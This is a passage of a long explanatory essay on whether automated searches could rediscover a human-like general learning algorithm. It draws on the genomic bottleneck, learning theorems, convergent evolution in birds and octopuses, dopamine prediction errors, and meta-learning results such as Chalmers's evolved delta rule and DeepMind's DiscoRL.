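Zador calls the mismatch between the genome and the wiring the "genomic bottleneck". Some animals avoid it, such as the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. That is few enough for its genome to specify each synapse, and the wiring is largely the same from worm to worm. A mammal's genome has to supply rules for wiring instead. A rule can be much shorter than a description of what it produces. For example, "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size. Zador's more interesting example is an instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game.

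Zador suspects that the genomic bottleneck is useful. The human genome is about average in size for a mammal, but the marbled lungfish's is more than 40 times larger, so chemistry did not force ours to be so small. Rules that have to serve many parts of the brain may be more generic and therefore work better in new situations. He gives the similar wiring of the visual and auditory cortex as an example. This is a reason to expect a compact learning algorithm, in addition to the calculation of how much the genome could hold.

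But Zador's main conclusion is that most animal behaviour doesn't come from clever learning. Colts walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Deer mouse species differ in how long and complex their burrows are, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. Zador also gives an evolutionary reason. Suppose one species performs at 98% of its adult level from birth, while another starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. If the two are otherwise equal, more of the first species will survive to breed, and they will breed sooner. Learning is worthwhile when it leads to a higher adult level than instinct could, as it may when the environment changes within a lifetime.

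We can't tell from the size of the genome how much of it encodes innate wiring and how much encodes learning mechanisms, so Zador and Byrnes can agree on its size and still disagree about what it is for. Zador thinks a great deal of it goes into wiring that is useful before any learning. Byrnes thinks the cortex needs only a learning algorithm and that instincts are outside the cortex. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) treats the genome as a compressed code for both innate expectations and learning mechanisms.

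Zador and three colleagues later tested the bottleneck on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi et al., 2024). They used a small "genomic" network to generate the weights of a larger one. The small network received labels for two neurons and returned the strength of the connection between them. They alternated between training the large network on its task and training the small network to reproduce the resulting weights. They then measured how well a newly generated large network performed before it had any training of its own.

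On handwritten digits, a large network with about 600,000 weights reached 98% accuracy after ordinary training. A genomic network 322 times smaller produced a large network that scored 94% without further training. At 1,038-fold compression, the score was 79%. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of colour photographs in ten categories, 92-fold compression gave 76%, compared with 89% for the fully trained network and 10% for guessing.

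The effect on later learning was less impressive. The CIFAR-10 networks started out performing better but improved along the same curve as networks with random weights. A network that inherited its weights from the digit task learned to classify clothing slightly more slowly than one with random weights. Transfer from CIFAR-10 to photographs of house numbers went better. The compressed code helped as much as the full set of weights, and it helped more when the researchers transferred only the earliest layers. In a simulated running task, uncompressed networks often learned to tumble or slide along on their backs, while compressed ones ran conventionally and adapted faster when the researchers raised gravity by 50%. So compression favoured solutions that generalise, as Zador had proposed, but only in some tasks.

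Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, applied the idea to short-term memory. Their network read a stream of zeros and ones and had to report whether the sum of the last N digits was odd or even, for every N up to a limit. It grew by adding copies of one module. When the researchers trained the connections between copies directly, the number of trainable values rose in proportion to N and to the square of the module's size. When a small generator network produced those connections instead, the number stayed almost constant as N grew. With small modules, the generated networks were also more robust to random damage to their connections.

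These experiments show that a short code can specify a capable network. They provide much less evidence about how short a learning algorithm can be, because in both cases the researchers supplied the learning algorithm, gradient descent, from outside the code. The code specified ready-made wiring. If anything, the results support Zador's side of the disagreement, since they weaken the objection that a small genome is too small to encode elaborate instincts.

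### Whether the body adds information

In 2010, Kurzweil claimed that about a million lines of code might be enough to simulate the brain, reasoning that the brain's design is in the genome. The biologist P. Z. Myers objected, in a post that Gizmodo republished as *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*, that the genome contains no design of the brain, which takes shape only as cells interact during development. Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to reverse-engineer the brain from its DNA, and had used the genome only to estimate how complex the design could be. Myers answered in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (Freethought Blogs, 2010) that the genome supplies the initial information that starts a process, and that later interactions progressively add more.

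In Kolmogorov's sense, a process that follows fixed rules can add no more information than it takes to state the rules. The first billion digits of π look endlessly varied, yet a short program prints them all. An embryo can become vastly more intricate than its genome without its description length rising much, as long as we count everything that the genome relies on. The limit then becomes

description length of the brain's design ≤ genome + decoder + outside input

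The decoder is whatever turns DNA into a body. Part of it is the egg cell's machinery, most of which is itself specified by genes. The egg also carries chemical marks that affect which genes are active. Byrnes thinks these hold far less design information than the genome does, though he invites correction. The rest of the decoder is physics, which determines how proteins fold. The genome doesn't have to encode the laws of physics, but a computer program would have to include the relevant ones. Those laws are short, but simulating an embryo from them would take an impractical amount of computation. The limit on length therefore still holds, but the genome can't practically be used as the program itself.

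Input from outside the genome includes nutrients and hormones from the womb, and a great deal of chance in where individual cells end up. Chance adds many bits to the description of any particular brain. But it has affected billions of people differently and nearly all of them can learn, so the details can't be essential to learning. The mother's body supplies more consistent input, although a genome very similar to the child's built that body.

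Myers therefore seems wrong to suggest that development makes the limit meaningless, but right that knowing the limit tells us hardly anything about how a brain works. Even a small file can contain many ideas. If each mechanism took one kilobyte to specify, 100 megabytes would hold 100,000 of them. And the better a file is compressed, the more it looks like random noise, because compression removes the patterns that a reader could have used to make sense of it. The genome is very repetitive, so it is far from that extreme, but we still shouldn't picture 100 megabytes of it as tidy, well-labelled code.

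### Learning rocket engineering

Byrnes puts more weight on people's ability to learn rocket engineering than on the size of the genome. Rocketry, like medicine, is too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone's brain for it. Byrnes agrees that it has something in common with our ancestors' skills, such as making tools, tracking animals and learning which plants to eat, but he points out that what they share is extremely general. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* gives examples: something seen once is likely to turn up again, things often consist of other things, and they tend to be localised in space and time. If nothing more specific than this is built into the algorithm, Byrnes doesn't see how it could be impossibly complicated.

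This is good evidence that the algorithm contains no long list of facts about particular subjects. It is weaker evidence that the algorithm is short, because an algorithm can be long for reasons unrelated to any particular subject. Byrnes himself mentions AlphaStar, a system that learned to play the strategy game StarCraft. Its learning algorithm, which he calls rather complicated, combined supervised learning with several techniques for learning from rewards. Engineers add such parts to make a system learn faster or more stably, not because each kind of fact needs its own part. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to accumulate similar tricks, and a trick that speeds up all learning would help a rocket engineer as much as a hunter.

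Culture also makes the feat look a little less remarkable. Students learn rocketry from teachers, diagrams and equations rather than from raw experience, and people developed this material in forms that human brains could take in. A brain with fairly specific talents, for language or for imagining how objects move, might master the subject by putting those talents to new uses.

Zador goes further and denies that human intelligence is general. He compares it to a bird's flight. An aeroplane flies faster and higher than any bird but can't dive into the water to catch a fish, and he thinks that only a machine built much like a brain could match the particular set of things that people do. However, a machine may not need to match people in everything to learn engineering. The rocket argument makes it likely that the core algorithm is much smaller than the limit set by the genome, but we can't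 tell from it whether the algorithm would fill five papers or five hundred.

### Two theorems about general learners

The no-free-lunch theorem seems to count against any short, general learner. As Zador summarises it, the theorem states that no learning algorithm can be completely general, because each one does badly on some distribution of data. For example, suppose that a hidden string has three binary digits, that all eight possible strings are equally likely, and that the first two digits turn out to be 1 and 1. The string is then equally likely to be 110 or 111. A learner can guess 1, which continues the pattern, or 0, which breaks it, but either guess is right half the time, and no other rule could do better.

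To do better than chance, a learner has to assume something about the world, but the theorem doesn't require that assumption to be long. "Patterns tend to recur" is short, and it helps because our world is not a random choice among all conceivable worlds. The theorem therefore allows a simple human algorithm, provided that the regularities the algorithm relies on are also simple.

Legg's theorem is about how long a predictor must be. A predictor is a program that reads the beginning of a binary sequence and guesses the next digit. It has learned a sequence if, from some point on, it never makes another mistake. Legg proves that a predictor that can learn every sequence of Kolmogorov complexity n or less must itself have a complexity of at least about n, even with unlimited data and computing time.

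For any predictor p, the proof constructs a sequence that p always gets wrong. A program runs p to get its prediction for the next digit, outputs the opposite digit, and repeats this forever. This program is only slightly longer than p, so every predictor fails on some sequence that is hardly more complex than the predictor. A predictor that succeeds on every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of about n or more. Legg notes that the result also applies to agents that learn from rewards, since they have to predict which actions will bring rewards.

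People can't learn every sequence up to some high level of complexity, so the theorem isn't a serious problem for the second premise. For example, a few lines of code can generate pseudo-random digits that nobody could learn to predict by looking at them. The theorem also allows a short predictor to learn many complicated sequences. Legg's simplest example is a predictor that always guesses 0. It eventually learns any sequence that ends in an endless run of zeros, however complex the beginning.

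Another of Legg's results gives more reason to think that a short algorithm could be enough. He describes one short predictor that learns every sequence whose first n digits some program can produce in fewer than 2ⁿ steps once n is large enough. After reading n digits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps, keeps those whose output matches what it has read, and uses the first of them to guess the next digit. Any sequence that requires a long predictor is therefore practically impossible to compute. Ordinary data, such as speech or the weather, plausibly isn't that hard to compute.

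But after only 100 digits, this predictor would need more than 10⁶⁰ steps to make its next guess. A brain has to learn from limited experience and respond within a second or so, and Legg's theorems don't establish how long the shortest algorithm that can do this would be. If the human algorithm is complicated, the most likely reason is that it has to be fast and learn from little data, because a learner with unlimited time can be both very general and very short.

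Legg also proves that, once n is above a certain level, no proof can establish that a particular program learns every sequence up to complexity n. He puts that level at around 1,000 for reasonable choices of language and axioms. He concludes that developing very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental. That could favour an automated search, which tests its candidates without proving anything about them. But people can run experiments too, and the human algorithm may not be anywhere near powerful enough for this limit to apply.

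### Why a short program can be hard to find

If the core learning algorithm needed 1,000 bits in some convenient language, blind testing would have 10³⁰¹ candidates to try. A computer that tested a billion billion candidates every second for the 14-billion-year history of the universe would get through only the programs of up to about 118 bits, or some fifteen characters of ordinary text. In reality each test would take far longer, because every candidate needs time to learn. Other programs of 1,000 bits might learn equally well, and the search would need to find only one, but nobody knows how many there are.

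A better language helps because each bit it saves halves the number of candidates. Programmers can save bits by giving the search ready-made commands for multiplying matrices or computing gradients, so that it doesn't have to discover them. But even if a good language removed 99% of the 450,000 bits in five papers' worth of new ideas, the remaining 4,500 would be far too many for blind testing.

Guidance can make a much larger difference. Suppose the 1,000-bit program consists of 100 pieces of ten bits each, and each correct piece improves the score even while the later ones are missing. The search can then find the pieces one at a time. Each piece has 1,024 possible versions, so the whole program takes at most 102,400 trials, which a laptop might manage if the tests were quick. If the pieces are useless until all 100 are in place, the search again needs up to about 10³⁰¹ trials. The program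 is the same length in both cases, so we can't tell from its length alone whether a search would find it.

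## Why a search might converge on human-like learning

The argument's third premise is that searches over learning algorithms would converge on the human one. If each piece of a program helps as it is added, as in the example of the 100 pieces, that may be enough for one search to find the program, but it doesn't follow that searches in general would converge on it.

### Three conditions

An attractor needs three things. The search space must contain many encodings of the same solution, so that most starting points have one nearby. The search must be able to reach one through steps that each improve performance. And the objective must reward learning more than storing answers. Any one of these conditions can be missing when the other two are present.

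Suppose that only one program in the space learns well, and that a smooth path leads up to it from one corner. A search will find that program only if it happens to start in that corner, because from anywhere else it will climb towards something else.

The same neural network can be encoded in many ways. If two neurons in the same layer swap places and keep their connections, the network behaves the same, so a layer of ten neurons has about 3.6 million equivalent arrangements. But having many good solutions doesn't help a search much unless it has a way to move toward them. If 2⁹⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible 1,000-bit programs were excellent learners, testing programs at random would still take about 10³⁰ trials to find one.

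The objective can also be wrong. The Pac-Man engineer's outer loop might test every candidate on the same maze, with ghosts that always move the same way. Even if good learners are common and easy to reach, a network that starts with the best route in its weights will beat them. The search will then produce something like Zador's spiders, which are born ready to hunt. The obvious remedy is to vary the tasks. In *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning*, Miconi (2021) evolved networks on 14 simple memory tasks and found that they could learn one he had withheld. However, he wrote the rule for changing their connections himself. Grimmer considers it an open question whether an environment's variability or its complexity does more to favour general learning.

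The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* suggests why evolution should often favour learning. In its example, a business owner makes millions or billions of decisions, and the only feedback is one bit of information about all of them together: whether the company goes bankrupt. Feedback from natural selection is similarly coarse, since a death gives little indication of which of an animal's traits was to blame. An animal that learns gets feedback throughout its life and can correct one action at a time. Selection should therefore tend to favour some kind of learning in a world too detailed for the genome to cover in advance, but this is no reason to expect any particular learning algorithm.

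### A needle in a haystack

Learning can also create a path to a solution where none existed. Hinton and Nowlan's *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987) demonstrated this with a small simulation. Each organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, and one gene controls each connection. Only one pattern of connections is useful, so an organism with 19 correct connections does no better than one with none.

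There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible patterns. A population of 1,000 organisms tests at most 20,000 patterns in 20 generations, or about 2% of them. Even if one organism had the right pattern, its offspring would probably lose it, because they would take some of their genes from a partner with the wrong ones. When Hinton and Nowlan ran the search without learning, it never solved the problem.

They then allowed genes to take a third form, which leaves a connection as a switch for the organism to set during its life. In the set-up, as summarised in *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024), each gene starts with a 50% chance of being a switch, a 25% chance of being correct and a 25% chance of being wrong. Each of the 1,000 organisms lives for 1,000 trials and sets all its switches at random on every trial. An organism that finds the useful pattern keeps it, and the sooner it finds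 it, the more likely it is to become a parent.

Each organism in the first generation has a 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, chance of having no wrong genes, so there are usually about three such organisms. Suppose one of them has ten correct genes and ten switches, which have 1,024 possible settings. In 1,000 random trials, it has a 62% chance of finding the right one. With one more correct gene and one fewer switch, it would have only 512 settings to try and an 86% chance, and it would usually succeed earlier. Each additional correct gene now improves the score, although it was worthless before. Hinton and Nowlan compare this to looking for a needle in a haystack when somebody tells you that you are getting close.

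The wrong genes disappear within about 20 generations. The population then reaches around 55% correct genes and 45% switches, and Houghton reports that the mix doesn't seem to change after that. An organism with only a few switches finds the right settings so quickly that fixing them in the genes would add little advantage.

The simulation shows that the second condition can hold for a target that selection alone would almost never find. But the target was a pattern of wiring, and Hinton and Nowlan supplied the learning procedure, random guessing. They note that an organism must also be able to recognise success for this to work. *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks* (1990) describes their procedure as stochastic search, "not learning per se". A search for the human learning algorithm has to improve the learning procedure itself, and the simulation doesn't test whether that can happen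 in small steps.

The result also depends on the number of genes. With 100 genes instead of 20, only about one organism in three trillion would start without a wrong gene, so a population of 1,000 would almost certainly have none for selection to favor. Learning also reduces the number of organisms needed rather than the number of guesses. A thousand organisms with a thousand trials each can make up to a million guesses per generation, almost as many as there are possible patterns of 20 genes. Hinton and Nowlan reply that a trial takes much less time and energy than producing a new organism. That is true of animals, but in a computer it depends on how the engineers design the test.

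Cooperation, like learning, can create a path. Houghton replaced learning with cooperation by sorting 1,024 organisms into groups of four and counting a group as successful if, for each of the 20 genes, at least one member had the correct version. The average number of correct genes rose rapidly from about six to 16 and then slowly approached 20. Without cooperation, the search failed. Hinton and Nowlan say their effect is of little interest if natural search spaces already consist of gentle slopes, and they don't claim to know whether those spaces do.

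### Birds, mammals and octopuses

Simulations can show that convergence is possible, but evidence that it happens must come from separate searches. Evolution provides a few such searches. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals was a lizard-like animal that lived about 320 million years ago. Birds have no six-layered neocortex, yet crows count and use tools, and chickadees remember where they have hidden tens of thousands of seeds. The neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün says in Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) that a bird with a 10-gram brain does much the same things as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram brain.

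Evolution may have found the clever circuits of birds and mammals once, in their common ancestor, or twice, separately in each group. In the 1960s, Harvey Karten discovered that a region of the bird's forebrain called the dorsal ventricular ridge has circuits like those of the neocortex, and concluded that both groups had inherited them. Luis Puelles later found that the two structures grow from different parts of the embryo, and concluded that they had evolved independently.

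Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, recorded when and where neurons form in chicks, mice and geckos. In all three animals, one group of neurons receives signals from the thalamus, a second combines them, and a third sends the results to the rest of the brain. But the groups form in different orders. The neurons that receive the signals form first in the chick's dorsal ventricular ridge, but after other cortical neurons in the mouse. The team concluded that the circuits evolved separately but ended up similar.

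A companion study from Heidelberg University compared the genes active in individual cells and found that similar circuits in birds and mammals consist of different types of neuron. Its co-leader, Bastienne Zaremba, told Quanta Magazine, "You can build the same circuits from different cell types." This is some of the best biological evidence for the first condition, because it suggests that the same solution can be encoded in several ways and that evolution found at least two.

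There are three reasons for caution. First, both studies examined wiring and gene activity, and two brains with similar wiring could still follow different learning rules. Second, Rueda-Alaña and colleagues' conclusion assumes that inherited circuits would still develop in the same way, which not all biologists accept. Researchers also haven't fully settled the argument between Karten and Puelles. Maria Tosches, who studies brain development, thinks the results vindicate Puelles, while Güntürkün thinks they are closer to Karten's view. Finally, the two searches started with a lot in common. Birds and mammals have very similar inhibitory neurons, the cells that quieten other cells, and a third study found that they share stretches of DNA that influence how these brain regions develop.

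Bird and mammal brains are also only partly alike. *Conscious birds* reports that birds have layers, columns and repeated circuits like those of the cortex, but only in the areas that handle the senses. A crow's ability to plan therefore probably doesn't depend on a uniform sheet like our cortex. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* (2025) lists what clever birds and mammals seem to share: many neurons for combining information, a region that resembles the prefrontal cortex, a dense supply of dopamine to the combining areas, and a working memory that relies on changing patterns of activity. These features evolved separately, which suggests that they are hard to replace, but they are broad enough to be compatible with many learning algorithms.

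Octopuses are more distant from us, since their last common ancestor with humans lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses solve puzzles, unscrew jar lids and carry shells to use as shields. Their brains look nothing like ours except that both consist of neurons. Tosches thinks there are only a few ways to build an intelligent brain among vertebrates, but she calls the possibilities beyond vertebrates "a wild west". The octopus is therefore good evidence that evolution tends to produce flexible learning, though not always with the same design.

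### Dopamine and prediction errors

One piece of evidence is about a learning rule rather than a circuit. In the 1980s, the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference learning, a method by which a program learns to predict future rewards. The program doesn't wait for the final outcome before correcting a prediction. It corrects each prediction using the next one:

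error = reward received + next prediction − previous prediction

Suppose a monkey sees a light, then hears a tone, then gets a drop of juice worth 1. At first it predicts no juice from either signal. After each error, it adds half the error to the prediction it just made.

| Trial | Error when the tone sounds | New prediction from the light | Error when the juice arrives | New prediction from the tone |
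|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

On the first trial, only the juice produces an error. On the second, the tone now predicts juice, so the light starts to gain value too. After many trials, both predictions approach 1 and the juice no longer produces an error, but the light still does because the monkey can't predict when it will come on. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error is −1.

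Wolfram Schultz recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys and found that the cells fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once the animals had learned that a signal predicted the juice, the cells fired at the signal instead, and they fell silent for a moment if the juice didn't come. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that this pattern closely matched the errors in temporal-difference learning.

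Here human researchers and evolution seem to have reached the same rule in very different ways. The two weren't completely independent, because Sutton and Barto had drawn on psychologists' models of how animals learn associations. But those models described behaviour and didn't involve dopamine, so the match is still impressive. Neuroscientists still debate how much of dopamine's role the rule explains, since dopamine cells also respond to novelty and movement.

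The rule is also only a small part of a learning system. It fits on one line and assumes the learner can already recognise a light and a tone, but much of the difficulty of learning about the world is working out what to recognise. Dopamine is also much older than the split between birds and mammals, so its presence in both doesn't count as two discoveries. The match makes it more plausible that a search would find this component, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the search would find the rest.

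### Why our own history is a biased sample

Only one lineage on Earth has built a technological civilisation. Evolution's success here does not show that human intelligence is easy to evolve. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) explains why by comparing two possibilities. In one, brains can improve smoothly all the way to human intelligence, and most planets with life produce it. In the other, workable algorithms are so rare that only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. In both cases, everyone able to ask how hard it was lives on a planet where evolution succeeded. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some histories produce anyone to observe them.

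How far the bias undermines the evidence depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample from some group of observers, such as all intelligent beings. Every member of that group finds that its own ancestors evolved intelligence, so our existence doesn't favour either possibility. The self-indication assumption adds that, other things being equal, we should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely would then consider the easy one 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the hard one. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even evidence favouring the hard one by a trillion trillion to one would hardly matter. The self-indication assumption seems a poor foundation for the third premise, because it would settle a biological question almost regardless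 of the biological evidence.

Without that principle, the useful evidence comes from events that didn't have to happen for us to exist. Suppose we consider two hypotheses equally likely, that echolocation evolves on 1% of planets like ours and that it evolves on all of them. Echolocating bats are not our ancestors, so the selection effect doesn't explain why echolocation evolved here. Learning that it did should therefore make us consider the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first. Crows and octopuses aren't our ancestors either, so their abilities are evidence that evolution can get from simple nervous systems to flexible learning without extraordinary luck.

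This evidence doesn't cover anything that all these animals inherited from their common ancestor. Neurons evolved before the lineages split, and Shulman and Bostrom consider it possible that some obscure feature of the wormlike ancestor was both essential and extremely unlikely. They compare this to eyes, which evolved many times, but always with the help of light-sensitive proteins and control genes that already existed. If the unlikely step was the neuron, engineers may not have to repeat it, because they can start a search with artificial neurons. That works only if artificial neurons include whatever made natural ones so useful.

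The timing of evolution provides some further evidence. If someone has an hour to open several locks by guessing, and we hear only about people who succeed, the hard locks will all take about the same time on average, even if one would normally take ten hours and another a million years. The time left at the end will also average about as long as each hard lock took. Humans appeared more than four billion years into the Earth's history, when it probably had about a billion habitable years left. This leaves room for only a few evolutionary steps so hard that most planets would run out of time before completing them. The economist Robin Hanson calculated that with seven such steps, only 21% of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as ours.

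The calculation rules out a history that needed hundreds of extremely unlikely events. Shulman and Bostrom also use it to argue that at most one very hard step probably occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. But even one such step would make human intelligence extremely rare.

No other species has built a civilisation, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that intelligence rarely evolves. Humans drove all other hominids to extinction and now occupy the niche that another tool-making species would need. If the first civilisation usually prevents a second, most civilisations will be alone on their planets even if intelligence evolves easily.

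### Learning in general and the human kind

The evidence for convergence is much stronger for learning in general than for the human way of learning. Evidence from octopuses suggests that very different nervous systems can evolve flexible learning. Evidence from birds suggests that some circuits recur, at least among animals with a similar inheritance, and research on dopamine suggests the same about one learning rule. There is no comparable evidence for the complete arrangement of learners, connections and drives that lets people study medicine, because we know of only one case in which evolution produced it.

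In slides on the same subject, Shulman gives three interpretations of the abilities of octopuses, crows and elephants. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from such abilities, or it may require one more very hard step. Or the common ancestor's brain may have been unusually easy to extend, so that all its clever descendants benefited from the same luck. If people surpass chimpanzees mainly because of larger brains, different drives and culture, the first interpretation becomes more likely, since no new learning algorithm would have had to evolve. If the human learning algorithm is itself new, the evidence from other animals supports the third premise much less.

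A search could also settle on a different algorithm that is good enough. The result would still count as AGI, because the definition concerns what a system can learn to do, and people could use a machine that learned medicine in an inhuman way. The argument can therefore work with a weaker third premise, that searches converge on some adequate general learner, which is easier to satisfy because more programs count as a success.

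The weaker version has a drawback, however, because the human algorithm is the only one known to have led to medicine and engineering. Shulman and Bostrom warn that animals that behave intelligently may use algorithms that nobody could extend to the human level, just as a chess program can beat every human player and still be useless as a starting point for general intelligence. A machine search could likewise find a learner that does well on every task in the search but stops improving when engineers give it a larger network and harder subjects.

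Such a learner could itself be an attractor. Shulman and Bostrom describe a dead end in which the first workable type of nervous system takes over every niche, so a type with more potential never develops. An outer loop that scores candidates after a short trial could create the same dead end by discarding slow starters that would eventually have done better. Engineers have more freedom than evolution did, because they can notice the problem and start again with a different design. They could also let each candidate learn for longer before scoring it, although every test would then take more compute.

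## What automated searches for learning algorithms have found

Researchers have run automated searches for learning algorithms since at least 1990, so there are results to judge the argument by. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Byrnes wrote that people had directly invented, understood and programmed every learning algorithm his readers had heard of, rather than finding any through an automated search over a space of algorithms. He thought this was normal for engineering. People who wanted flying machines, for example, studied birds and aerodynamics rather than running an automated search through generations of body plans. Byrnes said he was not an expert on meta-learning and might have missed some exceptions, but he found it telling that none he knew of had led to state-of-the-art results.

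A search is an exception only if it did much of the designing, which depends on how much people had decided before it started. Searches range from one that set eleven numbers in a formula to one that wrote complete programs from school-level mathematical operations.

### Eleven numbers in a formula

Chalmers (1990), in *The Evolution of Learning*, evolved a learning rule for very small neural networks. Each network had between two and seven inputs and one output, with an adjustable connection from each input. The candidates were formulas for changing a connection's strength, w, after each example. A formula could use the input's activity a, the output's activity o, the correct answer t, and w itself. Chalmers allowed any weighted sum of these four quantities and their six pairwise products:

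Δw = k₀(k₁w + k₂a + k₃o + k₄t + k₅wa + k₆wo + k₇wt + k₈ao + k₉at + k₁₀ot)

A genome of 35 bits specified the eleven numbers. Five bits gave k₀ a sign and a size between 0 and 64. Three bits gave each of the others a sign and a size of 0, 1, 2 or 4. For example, suppose a genome begins with 11011, has 010 and 110 in the places for k₈ and k₉, and has zeros everywhere else. It decodes to k₀ = 4, k₈ = −2 and k₉ = 2, so the formula becomes

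Δw = 4(−2ao + 2at) = 8a(t − o)

This is the delta rule, which engineers already knew well. If the network outputs 0.3 when the correct answer is 1, the rule strengthens every connection whose input was active, by an amount that grows with the error, and leaves the rest unchanged.

To score a formula, Chalmers tried it on about 20 tasks in which a network had to answer yes or no to patterns of zeros and ones. One task was to report whether the fifth input was on. Each network started with random connections, went through its examples ten times while the formula adjusted the connections, and was then tested on the same examples. A score of 50% meant the network had learned nothing. The search started with 40 random genomes and ran for 1,000 generations. Better formulas left more copies, pairs of genomes exchanged stretches of bits, and each bit had a 1% chance of flipping.

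The best formulas from ten runs scored between 79.2% and 98.3%. Two were the delta rule and two were slight variations on it. Chalmers estimated that about a fifth of all runs discovered the rule. About 23,000 of the 34 billion possible genomes, or one in 1.5 million, encode the delta rule at some learning rate. A run tests at most 40,000 genomes, and the same number of random guesses would include the rule less than 3% of the time.

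The formulas scored an average of 91.9% on tasks that were not used in the search, compared with 92.3% on the original tasks. They generalized this well because the search used varied tasks. When Chalmers evolved formulas on a single task, they scored 89.7% on that task but only 53% on new ones, so the search had found a way to produce one particular answer. About ten tasks were enough to produce general rules. This is direct evidence that the objective has to reward learning, and that varied tasks can make it do so.

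Chalmers's result is much weaker evidence that a search can find an unknown learning algorithm. He acknowledges that it was no coincidence that his formula could express the delta rule. He expected that a search for backpropagation, which extends the rule to networks with several layers, would need either a far more complicated genome or one designed specifically to allow that answer.

### One part of a larger algorithm

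Many later searches keep a working algorithm and replace one part of it. A common starting point is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard way to train agents like the Pac-Man player by reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards. PPO makes actions that turned out well more likely, but penalises changing their probability too much. Let r be an action's new probability divided by its old one, and let A measure how much better the action turned out than the agent expected. A common setting applies no penalty while r is between 0.8 and 1.2. If A is 1 and r reaches 1.3, the penalty is 0.1, which cancels the benefit of raising r from 1.2 to 1.3.

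Lu et al. (2022), in *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, used a search to choose the shape of this penalty within a mathematical framework that includes PPO. They then analysed the result and used it to write a new algorithm as an ordinary formula. Both versions reached state-of-the-art performance in simulated robot tasks and transferred to unfamiliar settings. The team worked within a human-made framework because, they wrote, searches with minimal prior structure had so far not succeeded.

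*How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways to run this kind of search. In one, evolution adjusts the weights of a neural network that stands in for the missing part. In another, a language model receives the scores of earlier candidates and writes a new candidate as code. The researchers also tried distillation, which trains a second network or fits a readable formula to imitate the first network. They applied these methods to the PPO penalty and to optimisers, which turn gradients into changes in an agent's weights. The searches used a simulated four-legged robot or four simplified Atari games, and the final tests added other robots, a pole-balancing task and a survival game.

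The language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, needed to try only tens of candidates. An earlier evolutionary search needed 30,000 in a single run to discover an optimiser called Lion, even though it started from hand-designed optimisers. The language model's versions of the PPO penalty did worst on the training tasks and best on unfamiliar ones. Goldie and colleagues were not surprised, because the model's proposals stayed close to its starting point, PPO, which already works on a wide range of tasks.

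The language model failed badly when the optimiser had many inputs. Many of its programs produced errors, and it couldn't make good use of the extra inputs even with written explanations of them. In another test, its best optimiser was nearly the same as Adam, the popular hand-designed optimiser it had started from. Evolving a neural network took far more trials, but it was the only method that worked with many inputs and long training runs. The resulting networks are almost impossible for people to interpret.

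o3-mini dates from early 2025, and later models are much better programmers, so its errors may not tell us much about what language models can do now. Its need for a good starting algorithm matters more for the four-premise argument. A language model has also trained on much of what people have published about learning algorithms. Its proposals therefore contain a great deal of human design even when nobody gives it a program to improve.

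The same caution applies to a more ambitious project that *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* summarises. Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve, which combines language models that write code with an evolutionary search, to look for algorithms that learn games with hidden information, such as poker. One of its discoveries, VAD-CFR, is a new variant of regret minimisation that outperformed the best existing methods. In regret minimisation, a program tracks how much better its other options would have done and shifts towards those that would have improved its results most. People had invented regret minimisation long before, and AlphaEvolve found an improvement to it that experts would not have considered obvious.

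### DiscoRL

DiscoRL, a Google DeepMind project published in *Nature* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), left much more to the search. It replaced the whole formula that determines what an agent learns from its experience.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, people decide what the agent should predict. A temporal-difference learner, for example, predicts future reward. A DiscoRL agent outputs action probabilities and a list of extra numbers whose meaning nobody has specified. A second neural network, the meta-network, takes in the agent's actions, rewards and predictions. It outputs targets, which are the action probabilities and extra numbers that the agent should have produced. The agent adjusts its weights to bring its outputs closer to these targets. The meta-network is therefore the learning rule, and the outer loop searches over the meta-network's weights. Those weights start out random,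 so the first agents learn nothing useful.

The outer loop improves the meta-network by calculating how a small change to it would affect the agents' later rewards. Suppose an agent moves left with probability 0.50 and the meta-network sets a target of 0.60. If an update moves the agent a tenth of the way to the target, that probability rises to 0.51. A target of 0.70 would have raised it to 0.52. If agents in similar situations get more reward when they move left more often, the outer loop adjusts the meta-network to set higher targets there. The real calculation covers every weight of the meta-network at once, tracing each weight's effect through the agents' updates. The result, called the meta-gradient, gives the direction to change the learning rule.

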